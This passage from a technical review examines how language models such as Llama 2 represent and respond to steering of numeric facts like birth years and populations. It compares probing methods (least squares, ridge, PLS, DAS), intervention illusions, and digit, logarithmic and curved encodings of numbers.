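| 0.2 to 0.4 | 1.3 billion |
| 0.1 | 10 million |
| −0.1 to 0 | 40,000 |
| −0.3 to −0.2 | 25,000 |
| −0.6 to −0.4 | 20,000 |
| −1.0 to −0.7 | 12,000 |

The stated population never falls as the push moves upwards, and the correlation is 0.98 rather than 1 again only because of ties. But the changes are very uneven. The first small push upwards multiplies the population by 250, the next multiplies it by 130, and the following two change nothing. The full push upwards multiplies the original answer by 187,500, while the full push downwards divides it by only 3.3.

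This rules out both a linear response and a logarithmic one, in which equal pushes would multiply the population by equal factors. Heinzerling and Inui conclude that activation space is apparently monotone in this direction but not linear. They suspect that the plateaus are related to well-known numbers, such as the populations of China and the Earth. The section on jumps discusses this possibility.

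### Averages over 100 entities

The Popper and Zittau examples make steering look more effective than it is on average. The next table gives the mean correlation for each property, including three that were not in the regression results: the start of a person's working life, the date an organisation or place began ("inception"), and area. The last column repeats the best R² from the regressions.

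| Property | Mean correlation, Llama 2 13B | Mean correlation, Llama 2 7B | R², Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work period start | 0.90 | 0.81 | not reported |
| Elevation | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| Birth year | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Death year | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Latitude | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Inception | 0.70 | 0.53 | not reported |
| Population | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| Longitude | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.79 |
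| Area | 0.54 | 0.49 | not reported |

Zittau's 0.98 is well above the population average of 0.65. That average could mean that most places respond weakly, or that about two-thirds respond like Zittau and the rest hardly at all. Heinzerling and Inui do not report how the correlations vary between entities.

Two of the paper's numbers are hard to reconcile with its others. The paper gives the average correlation over all properties as 0.85 for the 13-billion-parameter model, but the nine printed values average 0.74. For the smaller model, the stated average is 0.65 and the printed values average 0.66, so the larger model's advantage is about 0.08, not 0.20. In the location search, the correlations for birth year in Llama 2 7B were 0.99, but the main test gave 0.82 for the same model and property. The search may have used people whose stated birth years were easier to steer, or averaged the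 changes over people before computing the correlation, which would smooth out individual reversals. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

Elevation is the most surprising row, with by far the worst regression fit but the second-best steering. Among the other properties, those with higher R² also steer better, though population and longitude tie on R². Heinzerling and Inui take the low correlations for population and longitude as a sign that the model doesn't encode them as well. Elevation makes that inference doubtful, because the same reasoning would make it one of the best-encoded properties, despite its poor regression fit.

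R² and the steering effect can differ because R² measures how well the activations account for differences between places, while steering changes one place's activation and tracks the model's answer. If nobody touches the volume knob during a concert, its position explains none of the variation in loudness, but turning it would still make the music louder. Similarly, an elevation direction could strongly affect the answer but have little connection to which places the model represents as high. It might even be a general direction for larger numbers, which could be tested by checking whether steering along it also changes other properties.

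### Size, plausibility and accuracy

A mean correlation of 0.84 is compatible with anything from a smooth change in the answers to a single well-placed jump. A model that answered 1880 for the lower 40 weights and 1930 for the upper 40 would have a Spearman correlation of 0.87. Telling these patterns apart requires looking at the individual answers.

In Llama 2 7B and 13B, positive pushes raise the stated birth year far more than negative pushes lower it. Heinzerling and Inui plot the average change in the answer against the edit weight, with bands of one standard deviation on either side. For the 13B model, the vertical axis has marks every 25 years from 0 to 150 and none below 0, so negative pushes must have lowered the year by less than 25 years on average, while positive ones raised it much more. Popper's component 5 shows the same imbalance. The axis for the 7B model also has no marks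 below 0, but the one for Falcon 7B runs from −150 to 100, so the imbalance is not universal.

Some of the recorded coordinates must be impossible. Latitude runs from −90° to 90°, so no real change can exceed 180°, and for longitude the limit is 360°. But the latitude axis for Llama 2 13B extends to 600° and the longitude axis to 14,000°. For Llama 2 7B they extend to 10,000° and 6,000°. The tops of these plots may belong to the bands rather than the averages, but if every latitude change were 180° or less, even the average plus one standard deviation could not exceed 255°. A few of the impossible answers may be errors in reading the output, since software that took 139°44′ for a single number would record 13,944. Falcon 7B's latitude changes stay between about −40° and 10°, which is possible.

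The correlation ignores size, so it doesn't penalise any of this. The protocol doesn't measure accuracy either, because an edit weight of 0.4 has no correct answer. Emneby and colleagues ran a test on Llama 2 7B that does have a correct answer. They gave one person's activation the value that another person has along a direction, so the stated decade should then match the second person's. With no intervention, the typical miss (the root of the mean squared error) was about 37 years. The best direction they found, which was trained for this purpose, reduced it to about 25 years. Control over the birth year is therefore real but imprecise, since the test covers only people born between 1900 and 1999 and an error of 25 years is a quarter of that range.

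### The missing random direction

A large enough push in any direction might change a model's answer, so it would help to compare steering with pushes of the same length in random directions. Heinzerling and Inui report no such comparison. Their controls with shuffled targets and random vectors apply only to the regression.

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) includes such a control. It used PLS to find a direction for answer correctness, then steered Qwen2 7B along it on 617 held-out questions. Going from the most negative to the most positive weight changed the outcome by 9.1 percentage points. A random direction changed it by −0.8 points and a perpendicular one by −0.3, neither distinguishable from zero. Controls can also change the shape of the response curve. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026), which compares several model families, the effect rose and then fell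 with steering strength once the analysis scaled the edits to the length of the activations and controlled for specificity. That result does not concern birth years, but it is a reason not to assume a monotone curve.

The closest thing to a negative control for numeric properties is a direction that Emneby and colleagues found to predict birth year without affecting it, so not every edit at that layer changes the year. But people's activations barely differ along that direction, so swapping one person's value for another's is a very small push. A random push as large as those in the 2024 experiment could still change the year.

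The signs of the correlations give some indirect evidence that the directions are related to the properties. PLS fixes in advance which way along u means "later" or "larger", so if the directions had nothing to do with the properties, about half of the average correlations should be negative. All 18 in the table are positive. Chance is a poor explanation for that, even though the properties are related and the 18 results are not independent. The argument fails if the researchers chose the components or their signs after seeing the results. It also can't distinguish a direction for birth years from one that makes all numbers larger, and it gives no baseline for the size of the correlations. A test against random directions would need to compare absolute values, because a random direction has no expected sign, and its positive and negative effects would cancel in an ordinary average.

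## Why do some directions predict a birth year but fail to change it?

A direction can predict birth years well but have almost no effect on the year the model gives. Elevation shows the opposite pattern in Llama 2, where it is hard to predict from the activations but easy to steer. In November 2026, Emneby and colleagues found that one such birth-year direction failed because of the way researchers fit the probe. They used three methods to find a birth-year direction in the same Llama 2 7B activations, then tested whether each direction could change the answer.

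### Three directions and one test

Emneby and colleagues used 8,000 prompts of the form "{name} was born in 19", all about people born between 1900 and 1999. For each prompt, they saved the layer 8 activation, a list of 4,096 numbers, at the last token of the name. The token after the prompt should be the decade digit. They took the model's probabilities for the ten digits, rescaled them to sum to 1, and computed the average digit, which they call the *expected decade*. If the model gives 70% to "2" and 30% to "3", the expected decade is 2.3. This measure picks up small effects that leave the most likely digit unchanged.

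The first method, *ordinary least squares*, finds the weights that minimise the squared errors in predicting the true birth year. It has a unique solution only if there are more examples than weights, so the study needed many people. *Ridge regression* minimises the same errors plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared weights. A larger λ makes the weights smaller.

The third method, *distributed alignment search* (DAS), learns a direction from the effects of interventions rather than by predicting birth years. It starts from a random direction and adjusts it by gradient descent until interventions along it have the desired effect. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes the general version, which trains a rotation of the whole activation space and intervenes on some of the rotated axes. With a single axis, this amounts to learning one direction.

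The intervention is an *interchange* between two people, a base and a source. The model runs on the base person's prompt, but the base activation's component along a direction v takes the value it has for the source person:

a_base becomes a_base + (v·a_source − v·a_base)v

Suppose the base person was born in the 1920s and has a reading of 2 along v, while the source was born in the 1980s and has a reading of 5. The interchange adds 3v to the base activation and leaves the rest unchanged. If the model uses v for birth years, the expected decade should move from about 2 (the 1920s) towards 8 (the 1980s). The *intervention loss* is the average squared difference between the expected decade after the interchange and the source's true decade.

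### How noise takes over a probe

The reason least squares can go wrong is easiest to see if we describe each activation by its coordinates along the principal components. These coordinates are uncorrelated with one another across the dataset, so the regression splits into a separate problem for each component. Let z_j be person j's coordinate on one component and f_j their birth year, both centred on zero. Ridge regression chooses the weight w that minimises

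Σ(wz_j − f_j)² + λw²

Setting the derivative to zero gives w(Σz_j² + λ) = Σz_j f_j. Dividing by the number of people, n, then gives

w = cov / (σ² + λ/n)

where cov is the covariance between the coordinate and the birth year, and σ² is the variance of the coordinate. Least squares is the case λ = 0.

In a finite sample, even a component unrelated to birth year will have some covariance with it by chance. Emneby and colleagues scaled birth years to have a standard deviation of 1, so for a component with standard deviation σ in a sample of n people, this covariance is typically about σ/√n. Least squares divides it by σ², which gives a weight of about 1/(σ√n), so an unrelated component tends to get a larger weight when people differ less along it. Ridge regression with penalty λ keeps this weight from growing without limit as σ shrinks, because the divisor can't fall below λ/n.

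The next table shows this calculation for three invented components, with n = 8,000 and λ = 10,000, so λ/n = 1.25. The loud component has about the same spread as the top principal component of the real activations.

| Component | σ | Covariance | Least-squares weight | Ridge weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet noise | 0.01 | 0.00011 | 1.1 | 0.00009 |
| Real signal, correlation 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
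| Loud noise | 160 | 1.8 | 0.00007 | 0.00007 |

Least squares gives the quiet noise more than four times the weight of the signal. This hardly affects the predictions, because a component's contribution to a prediction is its weight times its coordinate, typically 0.01 for the quiet noise and 0.5 for the signal. But the direction of the probe depends only on the weights. If thousands of quiet components each get a large weight, the probe points mostly along noise components, even though its predictions come largely from the signal.

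Most components in Llama 2 7B look like noise with respect to birth year. Emneby and colleagues used half of the prompts to find the principal components and the other half to measure their covariance with birth year. For 3,976 of the 4,096 components, the covariance was within three standard errors of zero. The other 120 fell outside that range, compared with about 11 expected by chance alone. Some of the 3,976 may also have a real connection to birth year that was too weak for this test to detect.

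### Prediction and control in reverse order

The prediction loss in the next table is the mean squared error, scaled so that guessing the average year for everyone gives a loss of 1. The prediction loss for DAS comes from a linear fit to people's positions along the DAS direction.

| Method | Prediction loss | Intervention loss | Variance along the direction | Angle to the DAS direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
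| Least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Ridge, λ = 10,000 | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.83 | 26.3° |
| DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.28 | 0° |

The methods rank in opposite orders on prediction and control. Least squares has by far the lowest prediction loss, but its intervention loss is the same as with no intervention. The DAS direction gives the most control but accounts for only 31% of the variance in birth years.

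The agreement between ridge regression and DAS is informative because they use different information. Emneby and colleagues fitted about a dozen ridge probes to predict birth years, each with a different λ, and used interchanges only to choose among them. The chosen probe came within 26.3° of the DAS direction, which was trained entirely on interchanges. Two random directions in a space this large are typically within about a degree of perpendicular. As λ increased, the ridge direction turned from the least-squares direction towards the DAS direction, then away from it when λ became too large.

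Even the best direction gives only partial control. If every interchange moved the expected decade the same fraction of the way from base to source, an intervention loss of 6.4 would correspond to moving it about a third of the way. An edit that made the model give the average decade for everyone would also roughly halve the original loss, assuming random pairs and a model whose stated decades are unbiased and vary about as much as the true ones. DAS edits differ from this because they depend on the source person, but the comparison shows that a loss of 6.4 is far from precise control.

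The problem with least squares in Llama would have shown up in a standard held-out test. When Emneby and colleagues fitted the probes to 80% of the people, the least-squares loss was 0.05 on those people and 0.38 on the rest. The ridge loss was nearly the same for both groups, at 0.27 and 0.28.

The least-squares losses also suggest that noise is only part of the explanation. Under textbook assumptions, fitting 4,096 weights lowers the loss on the fitting data and raises it on new data, by amounts that depend only on the number of examples. If the best possible linear predictor had a loss of 0.14, the formulas would give a fitting loss of 0.067 with 8,000 examples and 0.05 with 6,400, and a loss of 0.38 on new people. These match all three reported values. A loss of 0.14 would be half the ridge probe's, so the ridge penalty probably suppresses real information about birth year along with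 the noise.

The same pattern appeared in a four-layer toy transformer trained on sequences from a simple random process, where the correct output after any edit can be calculated exactly. Least squares had a prediction loss about 40 times lower than ridge regression, but an intervention loss 110 times higher. Least squares still predicted better on held-out sequences, so testing on them would not have exposed the problem in this model.

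A probe can thus rely on information that is real but irrelevant to the model's output. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe et al., 2014) warns of a related problem in brain research, where a decoder's weights can be mistaken for a map of where the brain processes something. Suppose one sensor records a signal minus some interference, and another records only the interference. The best decoder adds the two readings with equal weights to cancel the interference, even though the second sensor contains no signal. More data would not change those weights, because the second sensor does help with prediction.

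### What the failed interchange rules out

A combination of components could affect the output even if no single component does. To test this, Emneby and colleagues ran DAS again on Llama 2 7B, restricted to the 100 components with the largest least-squares weights. They found no direction that changed the decade. But these components hold only 34.8% of the probe's total squared weight, so most of the probe remains untested.

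The interchange along the least-squares direction also moves the activation very little, because two people typically differ by about 0.2 along it, compared with 2.8 along the ridge direction. But the least-squares direction is 84.7° from the DAS direction, so the two overlap slightly. A push along the least-squares direction would move the activation as far along the DAS direction as a direct push would if it were about 11 times as long. That might change the year, but the rest of the push would have unknown effects. The small interchange better tests how the model normally works, while the long push is closer to the 2024 steering experiment.

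The study also covers only one language model and one century of birth years. Choosing λ by its intervention effect requires a working intervention test, so someone who has only predictions can't use the method to decide which probe to trust. The researchers measured the intervention losses on the same people they used to fit the directions. This may make DAS in particular look better than it is, since it adjusted 4,096 numbers to reduce the same loss that the table reports.

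Studies of other concepts also find that accurate prediction does not ensure effective steering. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted linear probes to the directions that most influence later layers. This improved steering substantially, especially in early and middle layers, while median probe accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared a continuous family of directions at a fixed level of side effects and found that the best direction for detecting a concept was not the best for steering it. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) found no correlation (−0.002) between a probe's confidence on a medical question and the effect of steering on that question.

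### Why partial least squares fares better

The PLS directions in the 2024 study did change birth years, although Heinzerling and Inui chose them for prediction too. Part of the difference comes from the formula for w. The first PLS component weights each principal component by its covariance with the target and does not divide by the variance. In the table of invented components, the covariance is 0.00011 for the quiet noise and 1 for the real signal, so PLS gives the signal about 9,000 times the weight of the noise.

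As the penalty λ grows, the ridge regression direction approaches the first PLS direction. Once λ/n is much larger than any of the variances, ridge regression divides every component's covariance by nearly the same number, so the weights become nearly proportional to the covariances. In Llama 2 7B, though, the intervention loss was lowest at a moderate penalty and rose at larger ones.

The loud noise in the table may explain this. Its chance covariance with the target is 1.8, larger than the real signal's, so the first PLS component would give it more weight than the signal. In a sample of 8,000 people, a high-variance direction unrelated to the target can still get weight. Emneby and colleagues argue that a strong penalty does not simply favour high variance, because such a direction gets no weight, but that is true only of the population. The ridge probe with λ = 10,000 avoids both kinds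 of noise because it still divides by the variance when the variance is large.

Later PLS components can correct the first one, but they also bring back the original problem, because PLS with enough components gives the same predictor as least squares. With an intermediate number, PLS shrinks the least-squares weights heavily along low-variance directions but can enlarge them along others, according to *Deep Learning Partial Least Squares* (2021). PLS with a few components is a reasonable way to find candidate directions, but each direction still needs a steering test, as Popper's components showed.

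### When a successful edit misleads

An intervention can also succeed for the wrong reason. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that an interchange can change the output through a pathway that the model does not normally use. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x to its output through three internal units:

h = (x, 0, x), output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

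The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0. The input affects the output only through the third.

A base input of 1 has activations (1, 0, 1), and a source input of 5 has activations (5, 0, 5). Their readings along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 differ by 4/√2, so interchanging them adds (2, 2, 0) to the base activations and produces (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5, the same as for the source input. The edit appears to succeed completely, even though v does not include the third unit. It works by using the variation in the first unit to activate the second, which no ordinary input can do.

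Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is Mary. They used DAS to find a direction inside an MLP layer, which processes each token separately. An interchange along this direction cut the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, but replacing the MLP layer's entire internal activation made the preference 8% stronger. They recommend searching in the residual stream instead, because every update to a token's representation passes through it. They also recommend checking a direction in other ways besides measuring its effect on the output.

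Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". One of Makelov and colleagues' proposed tests removes the part of a direction that the next step ignores and checks whether the effect survives. In the three-unit network, the third unit, which carries the signal, also fails this test, because only 20% of its effect survives. Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak, since the interchange inside the MLP layer made the model choose the wrong name only 4.2% of the time. Their objection to the removal test is sound, but it doesn't make v a good description of how the three-unit network works on ordinary inputs.

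Emneby and colleagues respond to the warning by pointing out that their interchanges copy only values that the source person has. This rules out extreme readings along v, but not unnatural combinations. The three-unit example also copies a reading from a real source, and the result, (3, 2, 1), is still an activation that no input produces. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) make the more general point that an interchange along one direction can activate a pathway that the model leaves unused, even though it never moves the activation farther than the full difference between the two activations. The better defence of the birth-year result is that Emneby and colleagues worked in the residual stream, as Makelov and colleagues advise, and that ridge regression led them to nearly the same direction as DAS.

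Tanyel and Ayvaz propose comparing the effect of a learned direction with the effect of swapping the whole activation at the same place. The whole swap involves no training, so its effect shows what the model itself passes on there. For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts of the swap add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts push the output the opposite way. DAS is usually trained in a way that rewards a larger effect, so it favours such parts. In six small models, DAS trained this way had a larger effect than the whole swap at most of the places they tested.

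The comparison would not catch every misleading direction. In the three-unit network, the whole swap raises the output by 4, and so does the interchange along v. The perpendicular direction (1, −1, 0)/√2 lowers the output by 4, and the third unit raises it by 4. These three effects add up to the effect of the whole swap, and none is larger than it.

Emneby and colleagues trained DAS to match the source's decade, so training did not reward overshooting it. But Tanyel and Ayvaz found that even a fixed target can inflate the effect of DAS inside a network. When they trained DAS to reproduce the change that replacing the entire input would cause, its effect was larger than that of swapping the whole activation. When they trained it to reproduce the effect of swapping the whole activation, the two nearly matched. The source's decade is closer to the first kind of target, because the activation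 at the end of a name in layer 8 may not be the only route by which the name affects the answer. Emneby and colleagues do not report the effect of swapping that whole activation, so it is unclear how much of the DAS effect reflects what the model normally does. The ridge direction is less prone to this inflation, because the interchanges only helped to choose among a dozen probes fitted to predict birth years.

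## Why does the stated number jump instead of changing smoothly?

An activation can shift by any amount, but the model has to answer with a written number. That alone explains some of the plateaus and jumps in the answers for Popper and Zittau. Researchers have also suggested that models space numbers logarithmically, so that equal steps multiply the value by the same factor, and that the activations for successive numbers lie along a curve, so that steering in a straight line moves the activation off it. All three explanations could be true, but they predict different behavior between the jumps and suggest different kinds of edits to avoid them.

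### One answer from many probabilities

Before a language model picks a token, it gives every candidate a score called a *logit*. A candidate's probability is proportional to e raised to its logit, so the probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits. Suppose 1902 and 1929 are the only candidates for Popper's birth year, and the logit of 1902 exceeds the logit of 1929 by 4 − 20α, where α is the edit weight.

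| Edit weight | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit gap | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Probability of 1929 | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |
| Most probable answer | 1902 | 1902 | tie | 1929 | 1929 |
| Expected year | 1902.5 | 1905.2 | 1915.5 | 1925.8 | 1928.5 |

A model that always gives its most probable answer will output 1902 up to a weight of 0.2 and 1929 from then on. The *expected year*, which averages the candidates by their probabilities, rises smoothly from 1905 at a weight of 0.1 to 1926 at 0.3. The expected decade that Emneby and colleagues measured is the same kind of average. If discrete output is the whole explanation, the probabilities should change smoothly wherever the stated year stays the same. Heinzerling and Inui list only the written answers, so we can't tell whether the probabilities did.

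Adding more candidate years doesn't remove the jump. Suppose 1915 is also possible, and each year's logit changes with α at a constant rate that increases linearly with the year. The model answers with the year whose logit is highest. When 1902 and 1929 tie at α = 0.2, the logit of 1915 has gained 1.9 on that of 1902. So 1915 appears as an answer only if its logit started within 1.9 of 1902's, making it at least 15% as probable. 1929 becomes the answer despite starting only 2% as probable as 1902, because its logit rises faster.

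A number with an unusually high starting logit therefore remains the most likely output over a wide range of weights, and its neighbours may never appear. This may explain Zittau's plateaus at 1.3 billion and 7.5 billion, which are roughly the populations of China and the world. Text about population often mentions both figures, so the model may give them higher starting logits than, say, 3.1 billion. This explanation is plausible, but testing it would require the probabilities of the numbers the model didn't output.

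If each logit changes at a constant rate as the weight grows, each candidate can be on top for only one unbroken range of weights, so an answer that has lost the lead can't regain it. But along Popper's first component, the second digit of the year went from 8 to 6 and back to 8 as the downward push grew. The logits can't have been changing at constant rates there, so the many layers after the edit evidently did not respond linearly. Discrete output can account for plateaus and jumps, but it can't account for reversals on its own.

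### Digits instead of values

Llama 2 writes numbers one digit at a time. To change its answer from 1902 to 1929, it must first rank 2 above 0 as the decade digit, then generate a last digit to follow "192". A small change in the logits can therefore move the answer by decades and change the last digit too.

The model may also represent numbers by their digits internally. Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, started from Llama 3 8B's arithmetic errors. When the model added seven numbers, most of its errors were multiples of 10 or 100, as if one digit were wrong. A model that stored each number as a slightly noisy position on a line should make small errors.

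They then trained a *circular probe* for each digit. It maps an activation to a point on a circle with ten evenly spaced positions, so that digit t belongs at

(cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10))

and 9 sits next to 0. They fitted the probes to 1,800 of the numbers up to 2,000 and tested them on the other 200. The probes got every digit right for 91% of the numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. A single circle with 2,000 positions, one for each whole number, worked less than 1% of the time in both models. Most other bases scored below 20%. The tokens can't explain the result for Llama 3, because it has a single token for each number from 0 to 999.

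Levy and Geva tested whether the model uses these circles by giving Llama 3 8B prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and moving one digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should turn 375 into 325. The model gave exactly the intended number 10% to 15% of the time, depending on the digit, and came close about half the time. A straight-line edit aimed at a particular number succeeded less than 1% of the time. The digit code therefore has some influence on the model's answer.

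Such a code seems unable to produce the ordered responses of the 2024 study by itself. If a fixed push pointed towards the position of 2 on the circle for the decade digit, a stated birth year in the 1900s would rise through the 1910s to the 1920s, and one in the 1940s would fall to the 1920s. A larger push would leave both there. That contradicts the average correlation of 0.84 between edit weight and birth year.

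The model's answers for Popper don't show any obvious sign of digits changing separately either. If a push changed one digit and left the others unchanged, many of his steered birth years would keep the final 2 of 1902. Across the six components, the model gave about two dozen other years, and only 1882, 1932 and 2012 end in 2, which is about as many as chance would produce.

The two studies also concern different stages of the computation. Levy and Geva put their numbers in the prompt, whereas the model must retrieve Popper's birth year from his name. A model could retrieve a rough date as a position along a direction and compute the digits later. Levy and Geva acknowledge that a model may encode the same number in other ways alongside the digits.

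### Logarithmic spacing

The model may instead have a number line on which values are unevenly spaced. Psychologists have long proposed that people space numbers logarithmically, so that 10 and 100 feel as far apart as 100 and 1,000. AlQuabeh and colleagues looked for the same pattern in six language models.

Their prompts repeated three random numbers and then began a fourth, as in "12=12, 981=981, 105=105, 1003=". They saved the activation at the last equals sign whenever the model went on to repeat the number correctly. The first group of numbers was 1 to 20, followed by 40 numbers around 100, 40 around 1,000, and so on. They found each group's average position along the first principal component, then fitted a sequence to the gaps between successive averages in which each gap is β times the one before.

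If a model spaced numbers by their value, each gap would be ten times the last, so β would be 10. On a logarithmic scale the gaps would be equal, and β would be 1. A β below 1 means large numbers are packed more tightly than on a logarithmic scale. The table also gives the Spearman correlation, ρ, between position and value.

| Model | ρ, PCA | β, PCA | ρ, PLS | β, PLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 2.62 |
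| Mistral 7B | 0.96 | 1.05 | 0.88 | 14.87 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.96 | 1.15 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 4.65 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.93 | 1.33 | 0.91 | 1.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.41 | 1.14 | 0.93 | 2.00 |

With PCA, the spacing between numbers is close to logarithmic or more compressed in every model, though in Llama 3.1 8B the numbers are barely in order. With PLS, which distorts spacing, β is higher in all six models. A PLS direction like those in the 2024 study can therefore hide compression in the activations.

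This design confounds a number's size with its length, because the average number of digits rises by almost exactly one from each group to the next. A direction that encoded only the number of digits would therefore give a β of about 1. To check for this, AlQuabeh and colleagues repeated the test with strings of random letters of matching lengths. The main component explained less of the variance for letters than for numbers in every model. But in Mistral 7B and Pythia 2.8B it still ordered the strings by length, with a correlation of 0.89, and β was 0.60 and 0.53. So in at least these two models, length alone can produce what looks like a compressed number line.

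Recalled facts avoid this confound because the prompt contains a name but no number. For birth years in Llama 3.1 8B, β was 0.50, which AlQuabeh and colleagues read as strong compression. But they had sorted the answers into four equally sized groups rather than around powers of ten. If "equally sized" means equal numbers of people, and a few of those people were born in antiquity, the earliest group would be far from the others on any scale, and the gaps would shrink towards the present even if the model spaced years evenly. For populations, β was 2.48, but the places were so poorly ordered that AlQuabeh and colleagues call the figure unreliable. They did no steering in either case. Other researchers have since used tests of spacing from psychophysics, the study of how perceived size relates to physical size, as in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026).

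Nearly all the growth in Zittau's stated population came in three jumps. A logarithmic code for populations would explain why the upward changes were so large in absolute terms, but it would not explain the jumps, because equal pushes should then multiply the answer by equal factors.

Logarithmic spacing also affects how to average results over many places. Suppose steering doubles the stated population of a town of 10,000 people and of a city of 10 million. The average increase is about 5 million, which describes neither place, so the average factor of 2 is a better summary. If one town's stated population jumps from 40,000 to 7.5 billion in a test of 100 towns and the other 99 don't change, the average increase is 75 million. Heinzerling and Inui plot the average change in raw units, so their curves for population may mostly reflect a few towns whose stated population jumped to that of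 the world. Averaging the logarithms of the answers would avoid this.

Raw units also exaggerate the difference between pushing up and pushing down. For example, doubling 40,000 adds 40,000, while halving it removes only 20,000. Birth years show a similar imbalance in both Llama 2 models, but a logarithmic scale doesn't help there because it is nearly linear over the last few centuries.

### Curves through activation space

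The activations for successive years might also lie along a curve. Imagine five birth years, 1900, 1910, 1920, 1930 and 1940, at these points in a plane:

(−2, 4), (−1, 1), (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 4)

The first coordinate rises steadily with the year, and the second bends the line into a U. Suppose the later layers output the year whose point is nearest to the activation. If we start at 1900 and push to the right, the activation moves straight across the top of the U. The answer stays at 1900 until the push exceeds 2, then jumps to 1940. If we start at 1920, the answer changes to 1930 once the push exceeds 1 and stays there until the push exceeds 9. The answer never falls, but it can skip years or stay on one year over a wide range of pushes. An edit that followed the U would pass through all five years in order.

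Modell developed a way to find such curves. An ordinary probe predicts the year itself, whereas Modell's probe also chooses what to predict. It searches for the smooth function of the year, f₁, that a linear probe can match most closely, then for a second function, f₂, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. One function might rise steadily, while another peaks in the 1980s. A second regression finds the vector uₖ by which activations shift as each function fₖ increases. With three functions, the curve is

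φ(z) = f₁(z)u₁ + f₂(z)u₂ + f₃(z)u₃

where z is the year.

Modell used activations from Llama 2 7B for 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, with half of the works used for fitting. For the steering test, he took 1,400 of the remaining works, 200 from each decade. At each layer and for each target year, he added 100φ(z) to the activation at the end of the title, then recorded the probability the model assigned to each release year from 1945 to 2025. He measured an edit's success by the total probability assigned to years within two years of the target.

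The edits worked best at layer 8 or layer 14, depending on the work's actual release year. Their effect fell sharply after layer 15, and by layer 20 they did no better than not editing at all. The completed years track the targets in Modell's plots, but he claims only "some success", and accuracy varied considerably with the target year. The model nearly always answered with a year, except when the target was in the 1950s.

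Two features of the experiment limit what it shows about curvature. Modell did not test a simpler edit along a straight direction, which might have tracked the targets just as well. Also, by the definitions in his paper, φ(z) already has the size that a release year contributes to an ordinary activation, so multiplying it by 100 puts the result far off the curve. The edit may work because φ(z) points in a different direction for each target year, not because it moves the activation along the curve.

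Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared a curve with a straight line. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as how old Bob is if Alice is 30 and Bob is 5 years older. They averaged the activations at layer 28 of 32 for each answer from 10 to 100, then drew a smooth curve through the 91 averages and a second curve through the model's average output probabilities for the same ages. They did the same for weekdays, months and letters of the alphabet.

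They first checked whether distances in the activations match distances in the outputs. They then steered from one value to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line, and added up how far the outputs strayed from those the model normally produces.

| Task | Correlation with output distances, along the curve | Correlation, straight line | Straying, along the curve | Straying, straight line |
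|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The 0.999 for ages is weaker evidence than it seems, because Wurgaft and colleagues joined the points in order of age and measured distance along each curve by adding up the short steps between successive ages. If those steps are similar in length, both distances are nearly proportional to the difference in age, whatever shape the curves have. Even 91 random points joined this way would give a high correlation. The 0.36 is more informative, because it would also have been near 1 if the ages lay on an evenly spaced straight line.

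The steering results are better evidence. Steering along the curve moved probability steadily from each value to its neighbour, while steering along the straight line made it jump between non-neighbouring values, which Wurgaft and colleagues call "teleportation". Steering along the straight line also sometimes made tokens unrelated to the task more likely than any single value.

The two edits also differed in how much of the activation they replaced. The straight-line edit replaced all of it with a point between two averages, while the curved edit replaced only the 64 principal components that contain the curve and kept the rest of the prompt's own activation. Some of the straying may therefore come from losing information about the prompt that the curved edit kept.

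Wurgaft and colleagues also chose a sequence of outputs and searched for a path of activations that would produce it. The search started from a straight line, but in all four tasks the path it found was closer to the curve. The match to the curve was weakest for ages, with an R² of 0.47, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the other tasks. The straight line's R² for ages was 0.24.

Pushing activations in a straight line can give the right average but the wrong spread. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of random numbers from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next one roughly matched the bell curve. The researchers then took activations from lists with a mean of 300 and pushed them towards those from lists with a mean of 700. When a straight push had moved the predicted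 mean to 500, the predictions were much too spread out. An edit that followed the curved path of the activations kept the standard deviation close to 100.

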